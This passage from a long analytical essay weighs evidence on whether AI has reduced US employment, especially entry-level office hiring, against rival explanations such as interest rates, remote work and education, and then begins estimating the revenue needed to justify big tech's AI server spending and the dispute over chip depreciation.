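| Least exposed fifth | 1,000 | 1,070 | +70 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −194 |

This is a *difference-in-differences* estimate. Looking at changes removes fixed differences between the two groups, such as pay. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affected both equally, such as a general slowdown. If exposed employment had kept pace, it would have reached 1,070. It is 194 jobs, or 18 percent, below that.

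The shortfall measures the effect of AI only if young people's employment in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Economists call this the *parallel trends* assumption. They can check whether employment in the two groups grew at the same rate in the past, but they can't observe what would have happened without AI. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, and many home health aides are in the least exposed. The two occupations differ in education, whether people can work from home and what drives demand for them. Any of these differences could have made their employment grow at different rates even without AI.

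Employment in the comparison group can also change for reasons specific to that group. In the year before the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated its dashboard in July 2026, young women's employment fell by 5.4 percent in the most exposed jobs and by 3.6 percent in the least exposed. The gap therefore grew by less than 2 points, compared with almost 6 points a year since late 2022. The least exposed fifth contains only 6.4 percent of the workers in the sample, so changes in a few occupations can shift its employment figure. The lab describes the dashboard as a measure of correlation.

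### What the Stanford study found

The dashboard grew out of the study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, last revised in August 2026 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The 16 percent that Bernie Sanders cited in the Senate came from an earlier version. The latest revision covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026.

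The study compares the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three to avoid relying on one small comparison group. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been had it grown at the same rate as in the rest (0.89 of its starting level instead of 1.10).

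By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 percentage points in 11 months. The 13 percent in the first version, from August 2025, is not directly comparable because it came from a more complex calculation that compared workers within the same firm.

The within-firm estimates matter because they exclude the effects of problems that hit a whole company, such as a drop in sales, but they have become less convincing. Under the first version's sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of jobs has shrunk from about 11 percent to about 5 percent, which is small enough to be chance. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has changed less and shows a decline of about 12 percent. If AI were the whole explanation, one would expect the most exposed jobs to decline most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the change in the estimates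 to improvements in how they match and fill in occupation codes.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. This is evidence against a simple slump in demand for what these occupations produce, because a company that needs less software should also need fewer senior programmers.

The shortfall comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4 percent of the dashboard's sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the exposed occupations. A 19 percent shortfall is therefore roughly 41,000 jobs among 4.6 million employees, or less than 1 percent, which helps explain why employment across all ages still grew by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

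The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation goes with a fall of about 10 percent at ages 22 to 25, 4 percent at 26 to 30, and almost no change after 40. Young workers' employment shows no clear decline in occupations where users mostly work with Claude on tasks, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly there. Any other explanation has to account for this pattern as well as the overall gap.

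### Interest rates and a general hiring freeze

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet dispute that AI is behind the Stanford result. They point out that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Google sells AI, but anyone can check the dates. According to a summary of their work in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), job advertisements in highly exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, and those for junior and senior roles then fell roughly in parallel.

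Employment can fall only among young people even when employers cut junior and senior hiring alike, because young workers age into the older group and nobody replaces them. Suppose a firm has 100 analysts aged 22 to 25 and 400 older ones. Each year 25 of the young analysts turn 26, and the firm hires 25 graduates to replace them. If it stops all hiring and nobody leaves, a year later it has 75 young analysts, a quarter fewer, and 425 older ones, about 6 percent more.

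This weakens the comparison with experienced workers. A hiring freeze could also hit exposed occupations harder, because people often enter them after college, at 22 or later. In many less exposed jobs, people start at 18, so workers already in those jobs partly refill the 22-to-25 group as they get older. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report a similar gap in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. That answers much of the objection, though their figures for 18- to 21-year-olds are noisy.

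The evidence against interest rates as an explanation is stronger. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in their February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates affect overall employment, but argue that they are a poor explanation for the drop in entry-level hiring. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

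The August revision tests several other possible causes by comparing occupations that are alike in some respect other than AI exposure. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
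| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the result. However, the measure of how sensitive occupations are to interest rates reflects their reactions to rate changes before 2020, mostly through manufacturing and construction, so it may miss the effect of expensive borrowing on software start-ups.

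### Overhiring and the tax on software research

Technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists overhiring among the differences between occupations that an exposure score could pick up by mistake. Overhiring in technology is unlikely to be the main explanation for the gap, because leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Young customer service workers, for instance, have lost ground much as young programmers have. Banks and consultancies may have overhired too, and leaving out technology would not correct for that.

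A change in tax law could have had a similar effect. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including programmers' wages, over five years. A start-up with $1 million of revenue and $1 million of programmers' wages made no profit, but it could deduct only a tenth of the wages in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000. The rule gave companies a good reason to hire fewer programmers but not fewer receptionists, and the gap remains when technology firms are excluded. The gap also kept growing after Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States in July 2025.

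### Remote work and offshoring

Remote work is the rival explanation with the most data behind it. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) study 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. New employees learn a lot by sitting near experienced ones, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. Most work that AI can do can also be done from home, so it is easy to mistake one cause for the other. When Lambert and Schindler account for both together, remote work still predicts a fall in the junior share of hiring, but AI exposure no longer does.

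Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation with ADP's records and got the opposite result. By 2025, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.1 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. Adding remote work to the calculation increased that fall to 1.5 points, while the effect of remote work disappeared. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and job advertisements. One team also defines "junior" by the seniority of the role and the other by the worker's age, so a 30-year-old who changes careers and starts at the bottom counts as junior only under the first definition.

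The results reverse depending on which data are used, which suggests that AI exposure and remote work overlap too much for this method to separate their effects reliably. Only two occupations that people can do from home are in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Arntz and colleagues, 2026) finds that in Germany, the link between AI exposure and young people's employment is no longer statistically significant after accounting for remote work and the recession. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) also finds some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in summer 2026. The two causes may also work together, since companies that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

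Offshoring is a related explanation, because employers can often send abroad the jobs that people can do from home. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) notes that the Financial Times, among others, has suggested it. The Stanford team's evidence against it is that the gap also appears in occupations that people can't easily do at home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks. Tellers are a better example than bookkeeping clerks, because companies have sent bookkeeping abroad for decades.

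Offshoring could also explain part of the automation pattern, because standardised tasks that a junior employee can do from written instructions are the easiest to hand either to Claude or to a contractor abroad. A convincing test would need data on the same companies' overseas hiring, which American payroll records don't cover.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

The parallel trends assumption fails for the years just before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, restaurants and shops cut staff while office workers worked from home, so young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. That lead peaked in mid-2020 and had disappeared by November 2022. Employment in the most exposed occupations then fell about another 17 points relative to the least exposed.

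Brynjolfsson and colleagues take the second fall as a sign that something new was happening, because a return to normal should have stopped at normal. That is a fair argument, but the speed of the decline gives sceptics some grounds for doubt. A loss of 13 points in a little under two and a half years and a loss of 17 points in a little over three and a half both work out at about 5 points a year, so there is no obvious change of pace when ChatGPT came out.

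Other researchers have also found early declines, including Frank and colleagues in their 2026 paper *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Tucker, at the Census Bureau, finds that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though some of that trend may have started earlier. The Stanford lab says that with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that non-AI causes probably explain the earlier decline. The 2024 timing fits an AI explanation better than a sudden drop in 2022 would, because few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months.

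### Education and the national surveys

Of the adjustments in the table, the one for education reduces the gap most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to about 9 points. In their other sample, which starts in 2021, it is too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is 8 points when they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, but that is consistent with anything from a 19-point loss to a 3-point gain.

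The interpretation depends on why graduates' jobs are shrinking. Students who spent the pandemic in online classes may have learned less, and employers may have noticed. In that case, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI is good at textbook knowledge, so a high share of graduates may be part of what makes an occupation vulnerable. Removing the influence of education would then also remove some of AI's effect. Poor schooling can't be the whole explanation, because employment also weakened in exposed occupations with few graduates, and there the decline extends to workers as old as 30.

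The pattern is also much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. These industries employ 34 percent of the young workers in the ADP sample but about 22 percent of those in the survey.

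Most of the disagreement is about schools, hospitals and government. In the survey, young people's employment in these sectors rose by 13 percent in exposed jobs and fell by 12 percent in the least exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers explain part of this. The rest may be real, and some young people whom banks and software companies didn't hire may have found office work in hospitals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the whole economy, because ADP's firms may be losing jobs that other employers are gaining.

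The Stanford figures are good evidence that young people are finding it harder to get office jobs at larger companies. AI is probably part of the reason, since none of the other proposed causes easily explains why the losses are concentrated among young workers and in jobs where AI automates tasks. But the 19 percent figure is the whole gap, and AI could account for half of it or much less.

### Comparing companies that adopt AI with those that do not

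Exposure scores describe occupations, so they can't show whether the employers that use AI are the ones that stopped hiring. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, two Harvard economists, test this with online résumés from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which is under 4 percent of the total, but these firms account for about 16 percent of employment.

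Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. Six quarters after the trends diverged, it was about 9 percent lower at adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment kept growing. As in the Stanford study, the drop came mainly from slower hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits both equally, and again found a gap of about 9 percent. They found no sign that junior employment at adopters is unusually sensitive to interest rates.

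This design handles several of the rival causes better than the Stanford one. Its weak point is the timing, because the decline began in the first quarter of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over later. If those firms expected too much of AI, the jobs could come back. Alternatively, companies that advertise for AI specialists may already have been changing in other ways. Danish evidence supports this second explanation. According to the Stanford lab, Humlum and Vestergaard find the same decline among young workers in exposed jobs in Denmark, but it is unrelated to whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI.

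Even if AI caused the whole difference, the national effect would be modest. A 9 percent drop at firms with 16 percent of employment would reduce junior jobs by about 1.4 percent if juniors were spread evenly across firms, and by less if other firms hired some of the people the adopters turned away. The estimate leaves out firms whose staff use AI but that never advertised for an AI specialist, so the true figure could be larger.

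### A study that finds more jobs

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, reach a more positive result with records that cover nearly all American employers. They compare the same industry in different states. Texas's oil industry, for example, employs a different mix of occupations from Oklahoma's, so AI should affect the two differently. In an article about the work, they report that one standard deviation more exposure to AI raised an industry's employment by 3.9 percent by 2024. The gain came from work in which people and AI have to collaborate. They found no significant effect on employment where AI can do the task alone.

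These gains also began early, in 2021, when GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, was available only to a limited group of testers. Makridis and Johnston credit early business tools such as Copilot, but industries exposed to AI were also recovering strongly from the pandemic at the time, and the study's method may have counted some of that recovery as an effect of AI. The early start is as much a reason to discount this result as the Stanford one.

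The two results can still both be right. A large company may hire fewer junior analysts while new firms in the same industry hire other people. The Stanford sample excludes new firms by design. ProMarket, which also published the article by Makridis and Johnston, describes a working paper by Lodefalk and colleagues that found a similar pattern, with little evidence of fewer jobs overall but slower hiring of the youngest workers in exposed occupations. For premise 3, this means that AI could already be depriving some people of jobs without reducing the total number. The new jobs may not help graduates who can't get a first office job, for example if start-ups want five years' experience.

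## Whether AI job loss shows up in the whole economy

If AI were destroying jobs faster than the economy creates them, national statistics should eventually show it. So far, the unemployment rate has fallen, from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But that rate is poor at detecting the losses that payroll records suggest, in which employers hire fewer young people without dismissing anyone. Economists have therefore looked at narrower groups and other measures, with conflicting results.

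### Recent graduates in summer 2026

Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that produces the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year because new graduates are looking for work, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They thought 2026 might be the first year that enough employers used AI for its effect to show.

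Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump that summer. Difference-in-differences estimates also showed no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The official definition of unemployment generally requires a person to have looked for work in the past four weeks. Including graduates who want a job but aren't searching raised the rate by nearly 2 points, but this wider rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

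The test could easily miss a moderate effect because the survey reaches few recent graduates. If it reached 1,200 of them in a month and 7 percent were unemployed, sampling error alone would be about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. The earlier summers are also an imperfect baseline, since the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured had already reached 15 percent by July 2025. The result is better evidence against a sudden jump in 2026 than against a slow decline since 2022.

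The job market for recent graduates shows signs of a slow decline. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, reports that their unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Erika McEntarfer, who co-wrote the brief, ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025. The unemployment rate doesn't count graduates who wanted an office job but took work in a café instead.

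### Comparisons across occupations

SIEPR finds that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were pushing people out of work, unemployment should be rising fastest in the most exposed occupations, so the increase looks like a general softening of the labour market. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

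These comparisons can miss people who never find a first job in their field. The household survey records an unemployed person's most recent occupation, not the one they are trying to enter. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds a programming job and so never counts as an unemployed programmer. The mix of occupations would also change little if companies kept their experienced programmers and hired somewhat fewer new ones.

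*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds, unlike SIEPR, that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. These workers are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster. The choice of exposure score may explain part of the disagreement, since SIEPR uses one from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

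In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5 percent of firms say AI has changed how many people they employ, and as many report gains as losses. Soto and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that the evidence was consistent with "a buildout phase rather than the onset of broad-based displacement."

### What workers report

One can also ask workers directly. Dixon (2026), in *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now*, describes a survey of 1,250 employed Americans that the polling firm YouGov ran for him between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent said they had received a promotion they believed was related to AI.

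The United States had 163.2 million people in work in September 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), so 3 percent would be about 4.9 million people. That is many times the number of job cuts that employers have publicly blamed on AI. If layoffs and discharges ran at their 2025 average throughout the period, AI would account for about one in 15 of them.

The 4.9 million figure is shaky, though. Sampling error is about 1 percentage point either way, and careless answers matter a lot when an event is rare. If one respondent in 100 ticked "yes" by mistake, a third of the reported losses would be false. Many people also don't know why they lost a job. SmarterArticles cites a Gallup survey from February 2026 in which only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason for their layoff.

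YouGov surveyed only people with jobs, so the results leave out anyone who lost work to AI and was still unemployed. Everyone in the 3 percent was working again by the time of the survey. Millions of people could lose jobs to AI and return to work like this while unemployment stayed low.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In late November 2026 a new estimate seemed to show a much larger effect. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than one would expect from past growth. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. They extended the 2005–19 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gives 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual 31.9 million.

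White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. That decline accounts for roughly half of the gap, and the remainder is jobs that were never added. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If white-collar jobs would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, perhaps because the workforce is ageing, the projection would fall to 32.9 million jobs and the gap would be a third smaller. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

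Their figures on job advertisements don't depend on a trend from before the pandemic. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average, while across the whole economy it had barely changed. That difference fits the Stanford results, but it is too small to suggest that entry-level work is vanishing.

### The early November reports

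Earlier that month, several headlines said that AI was hurting employment. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) traces the claim to a Financial Times article about two pieces of evidence. One is a calculation by the financial researcher Eric Basmajian that annual productivity growth in information, professional services and finance, the three industries that use AI most, had risen from 2.2 percent to 5 percent since 2022. The other is a chart, apparently from Goldman Sachs, in which unemployment outside the technology sector rises with an industry's AI exposure.

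Productivity is output divided by the labour that produces it, so it rises if companies sell more or employ fewer people. Basmajian says the change affects about 15 percent of jobs, or 24 million. If output in these industries had grown no faster than before, the extra 2.8 points of productivity growth would mean nearly 700,000 fewer jobs a year, but it might mean no lost jobs if the gains let companies sell more.

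There is also some doubt about whether AI use accelerated productivity. The information industry includes companies that sell AI and cloud computing, and booming sales raise their output per worker even if no software replaces their staff. In July, Soto and colleagues looked at almost the same industries and found faster productivity growth there than elsewhere, but no clear change in the trend. The Goldman Sachs chart shows a correlation that has the same rival explanations as the Stanford gap, and Wilkins notes that the data cover only the United States.

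### How long it takes to find a job

The strongest evidence of a national effect comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) finds that the recent rise in unemployment came almost entirely from people taking longer to leave unemployment. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for people with steady work histories but by only 2 points for people who are unemployed more often. In the Great Recession, it fell by 19 points for the first group and 10 for the second. The recent decline was also largest among people from occupations with high AI exposure.

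Borovičková and Macaluso's follow-up article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), calculates how much each group contributed to the overall slowdown between July 2023 and March 2026. People from less exposed occupations account for about half of it. People with steady work histories in exposed occupations account for at most a third, because they are a small part of the unemployed. If the unemployment rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points, as in SIEPR's comparison, a third of the rise would be less than 0.3 points, or around 450,000 people.

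Even that is probably too high for AI alone. Borovičková and Macaluso infer AI's role from the gap between exposed and less exposed workers. A similar gap opened briefly in the early 2000s, which they attribute to the spread of personal computers. The dot-com crash, which put many programmers out of work, explains that gap at least as well. The aftermath of the 2021 and 2022 hiring boom could be having a similar effect now.

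### From a small group to a national total

The Stanford gap is compatible with national figures that show little sign of AI job loss, because the affected group is small. If the whole country had the same mix of ages and occupations as the ADP sample, its 163.2 million workers would include 12.1 million people aged 22 to 25, with 6.9 million of them in highly exposed occupations. A 19 percent shortfall in that last group would be about 1.3 million jobs, or 0.8 percent of US employment.

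That estimate is high, because the gap between 2022 and 2024 was a sixth as large in a national survey as in the ADP sample. Atkinson and Yamco, at the Dallas Fed, also get a much smaller number. They find that the share of people aged 20 to 24 working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. This age group is about 9 percent of the labour force, so a 0.9-point drop would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate.

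| Estimate | Jobs | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 percent gap, if the country resembled the ADP sample | 1.3 million | 0.8% |
| A gap one-sixth as large | 0.2 million | 0.1% |
| The decline that Atkinson and Yamco find | 0.14 million | 0.1% |
| The missing white-collar jobs, at all ages | 1.5 million | 0.9% |

AI may not have caused all the losses in any row. The first and last totals are close mainly by coincidence, since one compares young workers with their peers and the other compares office jobs with an old trend. Although the totals are small, young workers' losses also appear in data that isn't limited to ADP's clients. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, uses government records that link employers to their staff. He finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the industries most exposed to AI, mainly because employers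 hired fewer of them.

Even the high estimate of 1.3 million jobs would be hard to see in the monthly figures. Spread over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026, it is about 30,000 jobs a month. By comparison, Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the government has just cut its count of jobs added in September and October 2026 by 78,000. National totals also combine losses from using AI with gains from building it. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, when total employment fell slightly.

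### Why slower hiring moves unemployment less than layoffs

Someone who loses an office job usually starts looking for another and so counts as unemployed. A student who sees few openings may instead stay on for a master's degree or move home and put off applying. Either way, the student is outside the labour force, which includes only people who have a job or are looking for one.

Suppose an economy about the size of the American one loses a million jobs. If employers lay off a million people, 900,000 of them look for work, but if employers instead don't hire a million newcomers, only 300,000 of the newcomers do.

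| | Before | After layoffs | After slower hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 163 million | 162 million | 162 million |
| Unemployed | 7 million | 7.9 million | 7.3 million |
| Outside the labour force | 105 million | 105.1 million | 105.7 million |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Share of adults with a job | 59.3% | 58.9% | 58.9% |

The unemployment rate rises by half a point after the layoffs but by only 0.2 points after the hiring slowdown, although the number of lost jobs is the same. The share of adults with a job falls equally in both cases, so it is the better measure here. Kaymak and the Richmond economists find that slower hiring can still raise unemployment substantially if people who are already looking take longer to find work.

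People leaving the labour force also explain why unemployment fell in 2026. Rainey reports that the number of unemployed people dropped by about 900,000 in the year to November, but the labour force shrank by a million, so the number of people with jobs did not rise. If all those who left had kept looking, unemployment would be about 4.6 percent, slightly higher than a year earlier.

AI probably did not push many people out of the labour force. Retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force, and people AI had pushed out would often still want to work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 5.5 million people outside the labour force who want a job, but that number fell by 547,000 in November. Only 328,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them.

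Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks employers have almost run out of people to hire. But employers who are short of staff normally have to offer higher wages, and wages rose less than prices over the year (3 percent compared with 3.7 percent). More than a quarter of the unemployed had also been out of work for at least 27 weeks, compared with about a fifth in 2019. It seems more likely that few people are losing jobs and that those without one are struggling to find work.

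### What would count as broad job loss

Any test for broad job loss caused by AI has to be indirect. A reasonable one is whether the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job falls by at least one percentage point (about 1.3 million people) over a year while GDP keeps growing, with the steepest falls in occupations exposed to AI. Limiting the test to that age group removes most of the effect of retirement and longer education. Continued growth would rule out an ordinary recession, and steeper falls in exposed occupations would make a general cause such as immigration less likely.

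Other figures should change before that one. Employers can stop hiring much faster than they can reorganise a department, so job openings and hires in information and professional services would probably fall first. People from those industries would then take longer to find work. Layoffs would come later and show up within days in new claims for unemployment benefits, which the government publishes weekly.

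Hiring of young people has weakened, and workers in jobs exposed to AI are taking longer to find work. But new claims for unemployment benefits are still very low, and SIEPR cites data showing that job advertisements for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations. This is hard to reconcile with a broad collapse in demand for people whose work AI can do.

AI could also hold down pay without reducing the number of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and finds no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth where people use AI heavily. The decline is by far the largest among service workers and disappears among top earners. That pattern is strange for a technology that mainly does office work, and the end of the pandemic surge in low-wage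 pay may explain much of it.

### Premise 3 in its weak and strong forms

The weak form of premise 3 is that some people don't have a job they would have had without AI. The evidence supports this, mostly for young people looking for office work, though the number is very uncertain. The strong form is that AI has already noticeably reduced the number of Americans in work, and the national data don't support that. A loss of 3 percent of all jobs, or about 5 million, would be very hard to miss, but every test described here could fail to detect a loss of half a percent.

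Much of the evidence also predates the latest tools. Atkinson and Yamco's figures end in September 2025, and the Richmond economists' end in March 2026. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so the results are a weak guide to what employers will do in 2027.

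## Whether the companies can earn the money back

For an investor, spending is justified if it was a sensible bet at the time. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a project that has a 40 percent chance of bringing in $300 billion and otherwise brings in nothing. On average the project would bring in $120 billion, so a company that can survive losing the $100 billion is right to make the bet, even though the project will probably fail. A profitable project can still be bad for society, for example if a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills.

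To judge whether AI spending is a sensible bet, an investor first needs to know how much it has to bring in.

### What one year of spending has to bring in

The four companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If all four split their money as Alphabet did in the third quarter, about 65 percent, or $475 billion, will go to servers and about $255 billion to buildings. The servers last six years, so their depreciation is about $79 billion a year. If the buildings last 20 years, they add about $13 billion, for a total of about $92 billion a year.

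Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that power, maintenance and networking for AI servers cost about 4 percent of the original investment each year, which is about $30 billion on an investment of $730 billion. A 10 percent return adds $73 billion. With depreciation included, the required revenue in the first year is about $195 billion. If the servers last only three years, depreciation is $171 billion and the required revenue rises to $274 billion.

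Both totals leave out the cost of engineers and sales staff, so the true requirement is higher. But some of Amazon's spending is on warehouses and satellites, which AI customers don't have to pay for.

The companies also keep buying, and each year's purchases add to their costs. The table shows how these costs grow if the companies spend $730 billion every year on servers that last six years. The return is 10 percent of the spending not yet depreciated, so it grows more slowly than the other costs.

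| Year | Depreciation | 10% return | Running costs | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $92 billion | $73 billion | $30 billion | $195 billion |
| Second | $184 billion | $137 billion | $60 billion | $381 billion |
| Third | $276 billion | $191 billion | $90 billion | $557 billion |
| Sixth | $551 billion | $300 billion | $180 billion | $1,031 billion |

By the sixth year, the companies would need more than $1 trillion a year from these purchases. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, they would need about $267 billion from that year's purchases alone in the first year.

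If servers lasted three years instead of six, the required revenue would rise faster at first. By the sixth year, depreciation would be the same $551 billion, because in both cases the companies would be writing off a full year's worth of server purchases every year. But only three years' worth of servers would still be running, so the companies would have to earn most of the same income from half as many machines.

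### The dispute over how long chips last

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks technology companies are overstating how long their servers will last. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) quotes him calling this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era." He argues that Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, which shortens the economic life of the previous one. He estimates that the companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

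Burry published that estimate in November 2025, when spending plans were smaller. At the 2026 rate of spending, a modest error would produce the same $176 billion gap, because servers bought over the three years would only have to last a little under four and a half years instead of six. If they lasted three years, the gap would be about $475 billion. But "fraud" is a strong word, since Alphabet openly states its estimate of server life and any shareholder can redo the calculation with a shorter one.

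*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied at a conference in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Rental prices partly support his claim. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data, which publishes daily rental rates for AI chips, says that rents for certain older chips have risen as newer ones arrived. In August, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said that the company's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that she expected supply to stay tight until at least early 2028. Duprey also cites the 117 percent growth in Nvidia's data centre revenue, but that reflects what the chips' buyers are spending, not what they earn.

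High rents during a shortage are weak evidence that a chip will still be worth renting in its sixth year. Used car prices rose in 2021 because carmakers could not get enough parts, not because cars had begun to last longer. Duprey points out that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and reduce demand for older chips.

Rajgopal, an accounting professor, adds that a chip can have a sensible depreciation schedule and still be a bad investment. Suppose a rival's new chips do the same work at half the cost. The old chip may run day and night for the full six years of its schedule, but its owner will have to cut prices to keep customers. Nadella's point about software does not remove this risk, because rivals can use better software too.

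Construction delays can also shorten the time a chip earns money. A company normally starts depreciating a server when it puts it into service, so a server that waits a year for electricity loses one of its most valuable years with no depreciation charged against profit. The problem is real, since Microsoft blamed late deliveries of outside capacity when it cut its spending forecast. *Russell's Teapot* (Storm, 2026) repeats a more extreme claim by the writer Ed Zitron, that most of Nvidia's AI chips sit in storage for two to four years. That is hard to believe when cloud companies are short of computing and older chips rent for more.

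### What the servers earn

Carpinelli and colleagues work out the finances of a single rack containing 72 Nvidia chips. The rack costs about $3 million, or $4.5 million with its share of the land, building, power and cooling systems. Running it costs about $200,000 a year. In October 2025, cloud companies advertised such racks for rent at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so a fully used rack would pay for itself in about a year.

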